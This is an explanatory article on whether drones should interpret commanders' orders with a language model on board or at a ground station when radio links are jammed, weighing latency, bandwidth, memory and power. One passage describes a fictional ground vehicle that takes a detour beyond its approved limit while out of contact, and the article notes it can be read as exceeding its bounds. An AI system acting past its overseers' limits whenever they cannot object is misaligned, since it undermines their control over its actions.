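# On-board or ground-station language models for interpreting orders under jamming

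## What is interpreted, where, and what jamming cuts off

Drones and other uncrewed vehicles need exact instructions, such as coordinates, heights, speeds and times. Commanders give orders in ordinary language, stating a purpose and a few limits and leaving the rest to the recipient's judgement. Turning such an order into tasks a vehicle can carry out is called intent interpretation. People have traditionally done this, but a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now do much of it. A designer has to decide where to run the model. If it runs at the ground station (the computers, radios and people off the vehicle, at a command post or elsewhere, that give the vehicle its tasks), a person can check its output. A model on the vehicle still works when an enemy jams the radio, but nobody else can see its output during the jamming.

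Armies faced a version of this problem with human subordinates long before they had drones. Their answer is commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), a U.S. Army manual of command doctrine, the statement should fit in a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should remember it even without the full order. Subordinates decide how to reach the end state, within limits that the intent also sets.

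The practice matters most when messages arrive late or not at all. The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change before it did. Today the Army expects a subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation to try to reach the commander first. If that fails, the subordinate must depart from the orders, stay within the commander's intent, and report when the link allows. Matthew Corbett, an officer at the Army Cyber Institute, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that drones need something similar, because jamming puts a drone in the same position. But the Army wrote its doctrine for trained people who know their commander, and scholars dispute how much of it applies to machines.

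### From the order to the motors

Take an invented order to a small unarmed drone with a camera:

> A patrol of six has missed two radio checks. It was last reported near the quarry north of the river. Find the patrol so that a recovery team can reach it tonight. Do nothing that would give away its position. Report the location and whether anyone is hurt. Choose your own route. Be back at the launch point before dark.

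A drone can use almost none of this directly. A person or model first has to work out that "near the quarry" means a particular area on the map, that "before dark" means a specific time, and that the ban on giving away the patrol's position probably rules out hovering over anyone who might be hiding. The result of this interpretation is a tasking, a structured list of actions, places, priorities and limits that ordinary planning software executes. Here it might include a search box around the quarry, a height of 120 metres, a description of what to look for (about six people on foot), a ban on circling above them, a report to send and a landing time. A conventional planner turns the search box into a series of waypoints, and the flight controller, a small computer on the aircraft, runs the motors to reach each one.

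Converting commands into structured tasks is already a common use of language models in drone software; *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) lists it among the four most frequent of nine uses. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose a translator that takes the operator's words, the selected drones and the state of the map, and outputs a queue of short commands, never motor commands: fly to a waypoint, take off or land, move or turn, hover. They present only a design, without test results.

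*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a complete chain from language model to autopilot, flown mostly in simulation and sometimes on real quadcopters. The language model calls functions such as "take off" or "go to location". A server checks each call against limits on height, speed and location, then passes it on in MAVLink, the message format that most open-source drones use. The autopilot, which is the software on the flight controller, carries it out. The server acts as a simple plan checker, meaning conventional software that rejects a proposed plan if it breaks a stated rule. It can catch a waypoint outside the permitted area, but it can't detect that the model has picked the wrong quarry if that quarry lies inside the area.

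The control loops that keep the drone level run on board hundreds of times a second and need neither the language model nor the link. The model works over seconds and does not fly the aircraft. Once uploaded, the waypoints are also stored on the autopilot, so an outage need not stop the flight. In one simulated test by Ramos Silva and Burke, a 37.8-minute survey continued through a 4-minute disconnection of the script that had started it. The script used no language model, and the disconnection did not involve radio jamming, so the test is good evidence about where the plan is stored but weak evidence about jamming. When language models supervised the same survey, six of nine scored trials failed. Language models are poor at monitoring a long flight, and they check on it too rarely.

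### Two places for the model, and one for the reviewer

The language model can run at the ground station or on the vehicle. At the ground station, it runs on a large computer near the commander, but the finished tasking has to cross the radio link to the vehicle. An on-board model runs on the vehicle's own computer, so it needs no radio link to deliver the tasking, but the order must reach the vehicle before the jamming does.

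A "local" model may run on the ground rather than on the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems and counted 59 pairings of a system with a family of models. In 23 of them the model ran locally, in 24 it ran in the cloud, and for 12 the developers did not disclose where. Only one of the 22 systems had its model on the flying aircraft. Another ran everything on a laptop on the ground, so jamming the link would cut the model off from the aircraft.

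A language model that runs on the vehicle usually has to be small. Distillation helps by training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs on a chosen kind of task, and quantization helps by storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits, so that it needs less memory. A ground station avoids most of these size limits but adds latency, the time between needing an interpretation and the vehicle being able to act on it. On board, latency is mostly computing time. At the ground station, it also includes radio traffic in both directions and the reviewer's time, and if the link goes down, the delay lasts until the link comes back.

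Human review, in which a person checks an interpretation before the vehicle acts on it, belongs between the tasking and the planner. Before launch, it is possible whether the model runs on board or at the ground station, because a person standing next to the drone can check its tasking. Soldiers do much the same in a back-brief, where a subordinate restates the order and plan so that the commander can correct any misreading. In an early example from April 1864, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman with the work he wanted done, left the method to him, and asked for his plan. Sherman replied six days later and restated Grant's aim in his own words.

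Whether the model is on board or at the ground station starts to matter after launch, when events make the first interpretation of the order outdated. Reinterpretation means working out again what the order requires. In 12 of the 22 systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, the model is used once per instruction and has no further part in the flight, so a person has to start any reinterpretation. An on-board model could reinterpret the order during a communications outage, but no person could review the result. The usual proposal is for a person to set approved bounds before launch, which are limits on place, time, action and risk within which the vehicle may decide.

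Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe such a case in a fictional scenario. A commander gives a ground vehicle a spoken order to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, picks one of the three routes it offers, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle gives a back-brief and sets off. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% to the journey, within its bounds. Then a fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle sends a request, which doesn't get through because of a communications dead zone, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when told of it later. Hepworth and colleagues count this as initiative in the service of the commander's intent. A stricter reader could say the vehicle exceeded its bounds as soon as nobody was able to object.

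### What jamming does to a link

Jamming is deliberate radio interference that slows, interrupts or cuts the link between vehicle and ground station. The jammer may transmit all the time, or only when it detects a signal, which makes it harder to find; it may also pose as an authorised sender, as *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) describes. The choice between ground and on-board interpretation depends on how much of the link survives.

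In the mildest case, messages still arrive, but slowly. Stronger interference makes the link drop packets, the small blocks into which radios divide a message. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) treats delay, packet loss and loss of signal as separate faults. Designers should too, because only loss of signal is certain to produce an outage, a period in which no usable message passes between vehicle and ground station. A link too poor for video may still carry a few lines of text, and whether that is enough depends on the size of the message and the speed of the alternative. Small drones are still easy to jam because their links often share frequencies with Wi-Fi. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), a jammer of only moderate power can therefore cause heavy packet errors or cut the link completely.

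The two directions of a link can also fail unequally. *Interference-Asymmetric UAV Remote Control Links* (Lee, Maeng et al., 2025) points out that a drone in the air has a clear line of sight to many more sources of interference than a controller on the ground, so the drone's receiver suffers more. In the paper's simulations, interference on the uplink also slowed the downlink, because it drowned out the ground unit's acknowledgements of the data it had received. The paper studied ordinary interference rather than deliberate jamming. If jamming follows the same pattern, new tasking sent to the drone is more at risk than a report sent back, which would be a drawback of interpreting orders at the ground station.

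An enemy may jam satellite navigation instead of the radio link, or jam both at once. Without GPS signals, the vehicle may lose track of its position even if its radio still works perfectly. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the safety guide for one of the two main open-source autopilots, has separate settings for a lost data link and a lost position. A drone that has lost only its link can fly home, but one that has lost its position may only be able to land or descend where it is. Other sensors can help, for example by matching camera images to known ground, but a language model cannot supply a position, whether it runs on board or at the ground station.

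Drones in Ukraine routinely lose their link. Jamming has pushed armies there towards drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and Corbett's essay for the Modern War Institute mentions photographs of treetops littered with cable. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Based on those interviews, the report puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 per cent for those that navigate by themselves. That gap overstates the effect of jamming, since self-navigating drones also make up for unskilled pilots. The AI in them steers and recognises objects but does not interpret orders.

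### The older answer: a fixed plan and a preset

Drone operators can already prepare for a lost link without a language model by loading a fixed mission before launch and choosing what the vehicle will do if it loses contact with the ground station. This preset is one form of fallback behaviour, which is what the vehicle does when it has no acceptable interpretation, such as hold, return or continue the last approved task. The open-source autopilot PX4 lets the operator choose among ignoring the loss, holding position, returning, landing and, in the extreme, stopping the motors. ArduPilot, the other main open-source autopilot, treats the ground station as lost after 5 seconds without contact by default, according to its *GCS Failsafe* page, and can then return, land or continue its stored mission. It does not resume its earlier flight mode when contact is restored, so with "return" selected,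 a six-second gap can end a search unless an operator notices and switches the drone back.

Presets need little computing power and behave predictably, and an engineer can test them on the bench. They also cover more of an order than one might expect. "Be back before dark" needs interpreting only once, to turn it into a time limit. PX4 can then apply that limit without a language model, through a setting that turns the aircraft for home after a given number of seconds in the air. Another setting turns it back when the remaining battery time falls to the time needed to return.

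A preset plan becomes a problem when something happens that it does not cover. Corbett writes that autonomous military drones still follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without explicit human input. He proposes loading the key tasks from the commander's intent before launch. A drone that lost its link would then visit the listed areas in turn and, if it found something, fly back towards its operator until it could report. This extends what preset instructions can handle, and for any event that somebody anticipated, it is probably better than asking a language model in flight, because a person had time to check the answer. The argument for having a model reinterpret orders therefore depends on events that nobody anticipated.

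### The patrol flight

The drone looking for the patrol has 40 minutes from take-off to landing. Its planners expect jamming beyond the river to cause an outage from minute 10 to minute 30. At minute 20 the camera picks up five people under trees, some way east of the quarry. The patrol had six members. From 120 metres the picture is too coarse to show who these people are or whether anyone is hurt.

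Flying lower would probably settle the question, but it would also put a noisy drone above the people and reveal their position to anyone watching, which the order forbids. If the drone keeps its distance, the people stay as well hidden as they were, but the recovery team sets out tonight on a guess. The order does not specify whether its purpose or its limit takes priority, and the drone cannot wait long because it must fly home within the remaining 20 minutes.

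A preset handles this badly. If the drone is set to return when it loses its link, it turns round just after minute 10 and never sees anyone. If it is set to continue its mission, it flies past, and the recovery team gets a blurred picture of five strangers. A rule to descend and identify whatever the camera finds would expose the people it was meant to help. A staff officer looking at the picture might suggest, for example, a second look from the side at a distance, without breaking the search pattern. But no one at the ground station can see the picture before minute 30.

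## When fresh interpretation is needed and whether the link can supply it

A drone's order may need interpretation before launch, when the commander changes it, and when the drone meets something nobody planned for. These cases differ in how long the drone can wait and where the facts needed to interpret the order are available. Only the last case is a strong reason to put a language model on the aircraft.

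### Before launch, on a changed order, on a surprise

Before launch, there is usually time to interpret an order. The drone is next to its operators, the tasking can reach it by cable, and a delay only uses up daylight. Interpreting an order well depends on maps, the time of sunset, airspace rules and the positions of other units, and nearly all of that information is at the ground station. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a trained expert currently makes every decision in a drone's flight plan, which becomes impractical once operators fly hundreds or thousands of missions. The laboratory's ASCEND project therefore turned to language models, with the original goal of building a planner for search-and-rescue flights that complies with regional regulations. Such a planner could take three minutes to answer, so a designer has no reason to settle for a small model or skip human review at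 this stage.

A changed order comes from the commander and has to reach the drone over the radio link, so moving the model onto the vehicle does not help with changed orders during an outage. Suppose the staff decide, during the patrol flight, that the drone should search a farm two kilometres west of the quarry. The drone can carry on with its old task until the new order arrives. Usually the delay only wastes battery, but it matters more if the old task has become harmful, for instance because the drone's noise is drawing people towards the quarry. When the link works, the ground station can send a finished tasking as easily as the order itself, since each takes a few hundred bytes. The exception is an order whose meaning depends on what the drone has just seen, such as "go back to the last group you passed".

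Unexpected events arise at the vehicle, and the time available to respond varies widely. A power line ahead leaves a fraction of a second, which is too short for any language model, so ordinary collision-avoidance software has to handle it. A blocked landing site leaves between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. If the drone finds five people under trees who may be the missing patrol, it has several minutes before low battery or dusk forces it to return. The right response depends on the camera picture and the battery level, which are available on board, and often on a fact that only the ground station has.

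The vehicle also has to notice that something is out of the ordinary before anyone can interpret it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this in two stages. A small language model turns a description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software compares it with embeddings saved from normal operation. If none is similar enough, a large, slow model decides whether to carry on or divert. The first stage, including the object detector that produces the descriptions, ran almost 19 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a drone. The alarm threshold is set at the 95th percentile of the normal scenes, so about one ordinary scene in twenty triggers a false alarm. This matters little if the slow model is on board, but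 if every alarm sends a picture over a weak radio link, false alarms could use up much of the link's capacity.

### How a vehicle buys time

A vehicle's designers partly determine how long it can wait. The flight planner that Sinha and colleagues built assumes the slow model will answer within a fixed time. Until the answer comes, the planner follows only paths from which the drone can still reach every available fallback, such as a car park or an open field to land in. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while the model works.

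Sinha and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated scenarios, allowing the model 1.5 seconds to answer. The drone reached the model's chosen fallback in every scenario. A planner that kept fallbacks open but ignored the model's delay did so in 23% of scenarios, and one that started to plan a recovery only after the danger appeared did so in 15%. Actual queries to cloud models took longer, averaging 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step. Those models are now outdated, but the method does not depend on them. A drone that can slow down, hover or fly a holding pattern can use a slower interpreter than one that must keep moving.

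The guarantee requires knowing the longest possible wait. A designer can measure this on a bench for a computer on the vehicle, but the wait over a jammed link has no upper limit. Sinha and colleagues left to future work what the vehicle should do when the time runs out.

### Who knows what

A fast answer can still be wrong if the side that gave it lacked a decisive fact. The ground station has information about where other units are, the commander's current top priority and what the recovery team can manage tonight. The vehicle has its camera feed and readings of battery charge and wind speed. During an outage, the two sides cannot share this information.

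Suppose that at minute 15 of the patrol flight, one of the six missing soldiers reaches a friendly checkpoint and reports that the other five are sheltering in a wood. The staff now know what to look for. At minute 20 the drone photographs five people under trees. Its on-board model last received a message from the ground at minute 10 and is still using an order that mentions six, so it may well classify them as other people. The staff can't correct it because they haven't seen the picture. A larger model on either side would not have helped much, but a message of about fifty characters would have settled whether these were the missing soldiers.

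Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an opinion piece, argues that a drone's language model is only as good as the context it receives, and that armies gather most of that context away from the drone. Its example is Maven, a U.S. military system that combines data from many sources and had 179 live feeds in 2024, whereas a small drone may have one camera. The piece is about strikes, but a search drone depends on outside information in the same way.

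Missing facts may also do more harm than leaving a gap, because a language model may invent the missing part when data is wrong or absent. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this as one reason against using its models in battle. A simple precaution is to stamp every fact from the ground with its age, so that the model's input shows the figure of six is ten minutes old. Testing is needed to establish whether a small model would use the stamp properly.

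Sending the ground station's information to the vehicle is much easier than sending the vehicle's view to the ground station. The information usually fits into a sentence, whereas the view is a picture thousands of times larger. Operators can also load much of the information before launch. It will slowly go stale, but the vehicle can have most of it before an outage, while the ground station cannot get the vehicle's view in advance.

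### Adding up the delay

The two latencies are simple sums:

- Remote latency = upload + server time + human review + reply.
- On-board latency = computing time.

The upload time is the size of the message divided by the speed of the link, and size matters at least as much as speed. An order of 400 bytes (3,200 bits) takes 1.3 seconds over a very slow channel of 2.4 kbit/s, about what an early satellite phone could carry. A typical drone photograph of 821 kilobytes takes about 3 seconds over a link of 2.1 Mbit/s, which is nearly 900 times faster. Over the slow channel, the photograph would take about 46 minutes, longer than the whole patrol flight.

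What the link must carry depends on the situation. A changed order needs only text, sent in one direction. An unexpected event normally requires the drone to send down a picture and the ground station to send back a short reply. Although the reply is small, it travels towards the drone, the direction Lee and colleagues found more exposed to interference.

*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to justify running everything on the drone. The project's field radio carries about 100 kbit/s, so a 384-by-384-pixel image takes about 8 seconds to send. Cloud models then added 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average, with spikes above 4.7 seconds. The newest of these models, GPT-5.1, was already about a year old.

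The 8-second estimate seems too high because it assumes about 100 kilobytes for a very small picture. With more compression, the picture might have gone through in two or three seconds. The project's software also saves each verdict and consults the language model only when a new category of object appears, so the delay occurs once per category. Saving verdicts would help a remote model just as much. The better argument for running the model on board is that the drone can't send a picture during an outage, however small the file.

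If the ground station relies on a commercial cloud model, it needs a second link, which an enemy can cut without jamming the drone's radio. According to Defense One, the U.S. Marine Corps is evaluating software from Ditto that joins radios, phones and drones into a local network, so that AI tools keep running when the cloud is out of reach. This helps when the ground station loses its cloud connection, but not when the drone's own link is jammed.

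### One small model in three places

*Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most useful measurements so far, from running SmolVLM-256M in three arrangements. SmolVLM-256M is a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images, and its 256 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. The drone's computer was an Nvidia Jetson with 1,024 graphics cores, and the server had an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

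In the first arrangement, the whole model runs on the Jetson. In the second, the drone sends a compressed photograph to the server, which runs the whole model. In the third, called split inference, the drone runs the first part of the model and sends the intermediate results to the server, which runs the rest. SmolVLM can easily be split this way. One part turns the image into a set of numbers called visual tokens, and a language part uses the tokens and the question to generate an answer. Azimi and colleagues kept the image part on the drone and moved the language part to the server.

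The researchers tested on 70 frames of simulated power-line inspection and 150 photographs of damaged bridges, with 18 questions such as whether any component was broken. For the link, they replayed a 500-second recording of 4G speeds and picked out three stretches: a slow one averaging 2.1 Mbit/s, a moderate one averaging 43.5 and a fast one averaging 65.

| Arrangement | Data sent | Time at 2.1 Mbit/s | Time at 43.5 Mbit/s | Time at 65 Mbit/s | Computing energy on the drone | Peak graphics memory on the drone |
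|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on board | 10 kB | 2.77 s | 2.73 s | 2.73 s | about 26 J | 854 MB |
| All on the server | 821 kB | 3.87 s | 0.83 s | 0.77 s | none for the model | none for the model |
| Split | 376 kB | 3.59 s | 2.19 s | 2.17 s | about 15 J | 472 MB |

The on-board model was fastest on the slow link, and the server was fastest by a wide margin on the other two. Split inference was second fastest on all three, but it used less energy and took up less memory on the drone. The energy saving is small compared with the energy used in flight, since a drone that draws 200 watts in the air uses 11 joules in about a twentieth of a second. The memory saving could matter more, because navigation and object detection share the same memory.

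The on-board Jetson needed 2.76 seconds of computing per question and the server 0.72, so the server is faster overall only if the photograph uploads in less than 2.04 seconds. The photograph is about 6.6 million bits, which puts the break-even bandwidth at a little over 3 Mbit/s. Split inference could not have been the fastest choice in this test at any link speed. Its two parts took 1.41 and 0.68 seconds, so it needs about 4.5 Mbit/s to beat the on-board model, and at that speed sending the whole photograph is faster still.

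The figure of 3 Mbit/s applies only to this model, hardware and photograph size, and changing any of them can shift it a lot. With a 100-kilobyte picture, break-even drops to about 0.4 Mbit/s. A slower on-board model lowers it further. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports that on a computer with an RTX 4050, a laptop graphics chip, a model with 1.8 billion parameters answered in 2.3 seconds on average, while one with 11 billion took 31 seconds because it exceeded the chip's memory. If a server answered in 3 seconds, sending it the 821-kilobyte photograph over any steady link faster than about 0.24 Mbit/s would take less time than running the larger model on board.

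Human review favors the on-board model. Azimi and colleagues had no reviewer in the loop; with one, their 2.04 seconds would have to cover the review as well as the upload. If the reviewer takes longer than that to look at a picture and approve a tasking, the on-board model is faster at every bandwidth. A reviewed interpretation from the ground can therefore rarely compete with a small on-board model on speed. The case for it has to rest on the quality of the answer and the information available at the ground station.

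Azimi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which they name as future work. They ran the same tiny model in all three arrangements, which makes the timing comparison clean but leaves out the main reason for having a server, that it can hold a far larger model. Answering their questions about rust and cracks is also much easier than working out what a commander would want, and the 4G recording came from an unjammed commercial network. The results are good evidence about how computing time trades against upload time, but almost no evidence about which arrangement would interpret the patrol order correctly.

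### Why average latency misleads

During the slow stretch of the 4G recording, the link's speed ranged from zero to nearly 11 Mbit/s. Azimi and colleagues' upload times equal the message size divided by the average speed, so they don't show when the link carried nothing. A photograph sent at one of those moments would have had to wait for the link to recover.

A hypothetical link that alternates between 15 seconds at 4.2 Mbit/s and 15 seconds of no service shows how large the error can be. At the average rate of 2.1 Mbit/s, the 821-kilobyte photograph would take 3.1 seconds to upload. It actually takes 1.6 seconds if sent at the start of a working period and 16.6 seconds if sent just as the link drops. Averaged over all starting times, the upload takes about 6 seconds, twice the estimate, and even that average doesn't show the long waits that would do the most harm.

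Longer outages make the average bandwidth misleading. If the patrol drone had 43.5 Mbit/s for half its flight and nothing for the other half, its average would be almost 22 Mbit/s, about seven times the break-even bandwidth. A designer relying on that average would put the model on the server, but a photograph taken at minute 20, during the outage, would not reach the ground for ten minutes. A more useful measure is the share of moments at which a request would be answered within the time the vehicle can wait, calculated separately for each kind of event.

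Packet loss can also be a misleading measure of link quality. In the flight tests for *AQUILA* (2025), a fixed-wing drone climbed in tight spirals to 500 metres while its modem recorded the quality of a 4G link. Packet loss was zero at every height. The 4G system protects data heavily and resends damaged blocks, so a bad signal showed up as erratic delays and sudden spikes in latency. Software that measured only packet loss would have missed these problems.

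A link can also fail while it is still fast. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) describes a drone that carried a satellite connection and shared it by Wi-Fi with a user on the ground. Downloads ran at about 90 Mbit/s when the user was within 50 metres and about 30 Mbit/s at 150 to 200 metres. Beyond 200 metres there was no link. A controller that chose between the server and the on-board model by current speed would have kept choosing the server until the link dropped. When the drone flew back, the speed recovered gradually, reaching about 18 Mbit/s down and 10 Mbit/s up after roughly a minute. Distance caused these failures, and a jammer may produce a different pattern, but a drone flying into a jammed area could lose its link just as suddenly.

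A drone's route determines when it can consult the ground. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) notes that most research on remote models for robots deals with deploying and scheduling the computing service, although the robot's movement through good and bad coverage also affects performance. This suggests planning a drone's route and its questions together, for example by scheduling returns to radio contact.

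### Split inference in a jammed area

Split inference can be a compromise between ground and vehicle when the link is slow. *AVERY* (Bhattacharjya, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for disaster-response drones built around LISA-7B, a model that outlines whatever the operator asks for, such as people near a submerged car. The drone, which the researchers represented with a Jetson AGX Xavier, can compress its intermediate results to 2.92, 1.35 or 0.83 megabytes. A controller on the drone measures the link and chooses among the sizes that still allow one update every two seconds. At that rate, the largest size needs 11.68 Mbit/s and the smallest, by the same calculation, about 3.3. Shrinking the message only lowered the score for how well the model's outlines match the correct ones from 84.4% to 80.7%.

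Below 3.3 Mbit/s, the controller reports that no detailed option is feasible. A lighter mode sends less data and returns only text, but it needs the server too. The researchers ran their 20-minute simulated test at 8 to 20 Mbit/s, so it did not cover speeds below 3.3 Mbit/s or an outage.

Noise is a more awkward problem, because intermediate results can arrive damaged without anyone noticing. *FRESHLATENT* (Bhattacharjya, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, studies this problem. In its simulations, images compressed with HEVC, a standard video format, failed to decode once the signal was less than about 20 times as strong as the noise. The receiver can detect this failure, but distorted intermediate results still go into the server's half of the model, which then outlines the wrong area.

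Training the compression step on noisy transmissions rather than clean ones raised the overlap score by about 21 points when noise was as strong as the signal and the data limit was tightest. The step took only 4 to 15 milliseconds. However, the simulated noise was random, while a jammer can choose when and how to interfere. The paper does not specify what the drone should do when the link becomes too unreliable.

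Split inference fails in a full outage because the drone cannot reach the half of the model that runs on the server. In the arrangement that Azimi and colleagues tested, the drone would still produce visual tokens but could not turn them into an answer. Keeping a complete model on the drone as a reserve would remove most of the memory saving. For a vehicle likely to face long outages, split inference can improve the answers while the link is up, but it cannot replace either an on-board model or a sensible fallback behaviour.

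### The patrol flight

Before the drone takes off, the commander's staff use the largest model available to interpret the order at the ground station, then check the result. They keep a text channel open for changed orders for as long as the jamming allows, since 2.4 kbit/s is enough to send them. The remaining case is the five people under the trees at minute 20.

If the drone comes back across the river at minute 30, as the outage ends, it will have just enough time to get home when its photograph reaches the ground station. An excellent interpretation made there can still guide the recovery team, but only one made on board can change what the drone does, such as sending it back for a second look.

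The on-board model can be slow. The drone has a few minutes before it must turn for the river, and it can continue its search pattern while the model computes, which also keeps it from circling above the people. At 10 metres per second, it would fly about 30 metres during a 3-second answer and about 300 metres during a 31-second one, and either distance is acceptable. The designers of this drone should therefore choose the on-board model that interprets the situation best, even if it is ten times slower than the smallest one, provided the hardware can hold it.

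The jamming may also be weaker than expected and leave the drone a 2.4 kbit/s link. The full photograph would still be too large to send. A 5-kilobyte crop showing the five figures would take about 17 seconds, and a sentence giving their number and position would take less than one. The crop is better evidence, because a reviewer who gets only the sentence has to trust the drone's own description of what it saw. But every second of transmission gives an enemy's direction finders longer to locate the drone, and the order forbids anything that would give away the patrol's position.

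## Fitting a language model into a vehicle's memory, power and time

The patrol drone can wait a few minutes for an answer, so its designers want the most capable language model that its computer can hold and run in that time. They can estimate much of this with arithmetic before buying anything. Memory determines whether a model will load, and the drone's payload and battery determine how much memory it can carry. But arithmetic can't show whether a model's software will work on a particular board, and software problems can rule out models that would easily fit.

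### How much memory a model needs

Most of a model's memory goes to its weights, and its number of parameters is simply a count of them. The sum is:

- Memory for weights, in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.
- Total memory = memory for weights + working memory for the context.

Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so the weights of a model with 3 billion parameters need 6 GB of memory, and those of a model with 8 billion need 16 GB. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits reduces this to 1.5 GB and 4 GB. The reduction matters a great deal on a small drone, whose computer may have only 8 GB for everything it runs.

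In a common form of quantization, software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale factor for each group and rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values (16 with four bits). The scale factors add about half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file uses about 4.5 bits per weight. Rounding changes almost every weight a little, and this degrades some models much more than others.

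The context is everything the model must take into account, such as the order, the rules, the latest camera and battery readings and whatever it has written so far. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token they store intermediate numbers to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, stores about 131,000 bytes per token at 16-bit precision. The patrol order alone has fewer than 100 tokens, but an order and situation report totalling 4,000 tokens would add 0.5 GB of memory. A mission log of 32,000 tokens would add 4.2 GB, more than the model's weights take up at 4 bits.

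Measured memory use is higher than the calculated size of the weights. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran LFM2 2.6B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, at 4 bits per parameter. The weights should take 1.3 GB, but memory use peaked at 2.2 GB with fairly short prompts. A designer should allow about a gigabyte beyond the weights, plus room for the operating system, navigation and object detection.

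### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model works in two phases, and different parts of the computer limit them. While it reads the prompt, the chip can process many tokens at once, so the speed depends mainly on how many calculations the chip can do per second. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the calculations. This gives a rough ceiling on writing speed:

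- Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ memory for weights.

One current example is NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, a computer module of about 7 by 4.5 centimetres. NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 102 GB per second. At that bandwidth, a 3-billion-parameter model could write at most 17 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 68 with 4-bit weights. An 8-billion-parameter model could write at most about 26 with 4-bit weights, and with 16-bit weights it would not fit in the module's 8 GB of memory.

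Actual speeds are lower. NVIDIA reports 9 tokens per second for Nemotron 3 Nano 9B on the developer-kit version of this computer. If the model's weights took 4 bits each, the ceiling would be about 23 tokens per second, and the reported speed would be roughly 40% of that.

The same page illustrates the memory bottleneck with figures for the much larger Jetson Thor, on which a Mistral 3 model generates 52 tokens per second for one request and 273 in total for eight simultaneous requests. Total output rises because the eight requests can share each fetch of the model's weights from memory. This doesn't directly help a drone with one urgent question, but the drone could use the spare capacity to produce several independent interpretations of the same situation.

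Speculative decoding, which NVIDIA recommends alongside quantization, gets around the ceiling in a similar way. Usually, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so fetching its weights once can yield several tokens.

The writing time depends largely on the length of the answer. At 9 tokens per second, a single letter takes about a tenth of a second, a 200-token tasking takes 22 seconds, and 2,000 tokens of step-by-step reasoning take nearly four minutes. The patrol drone has time for the tasking but may not for the reasoning. Designers can reduce reading time more easily. The order and the rules stay the same throughout the flight, so the model can read them before take-off, keep the intermediate numbers in memory, and read only new input in the air.

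### What a bigger computer costs in the air

A larger computer can hold a better model, but it shortens the flight. The table assumes that the patrol drone draws 200 watts and can fly for 40 minutes without a language-model computer. It lists NVIDIA's specifications for each computer and the drone's flight time if that computer ran at full power throughout, ignoring the computer's weight.

| Computer | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Flight time left |
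|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | 36 min |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | 33 min |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 31 min |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 24 min |

These are worst cases, because a model that interprets orders runs only occasionally. A 22-second answer at 25 watts uses 550 joules, less than the drone uses in three seconds of flight. But the drone must supply the computer's idle power and carry its weight the whole time. A Thor module weighs about 0.35 kg according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Series Modules Datasheet* (2025), not counting a carrier board or a bigger battery. Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that packaging can multiply a chip's weight by ten. The smallest drones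 in their study weigh 250 grams in total, less than the bare Thor module.

More memory lets a computer hold a larger model but doesn't always make it faster. The Orin NX has twice the memory of the Orin Nano but almost the same bandwidth, so it can hold a model twice as large, which will generate text at about half the speed of the smaller one. The larger model may be worth the delay on the patrol drone, where slower output is acceptable.

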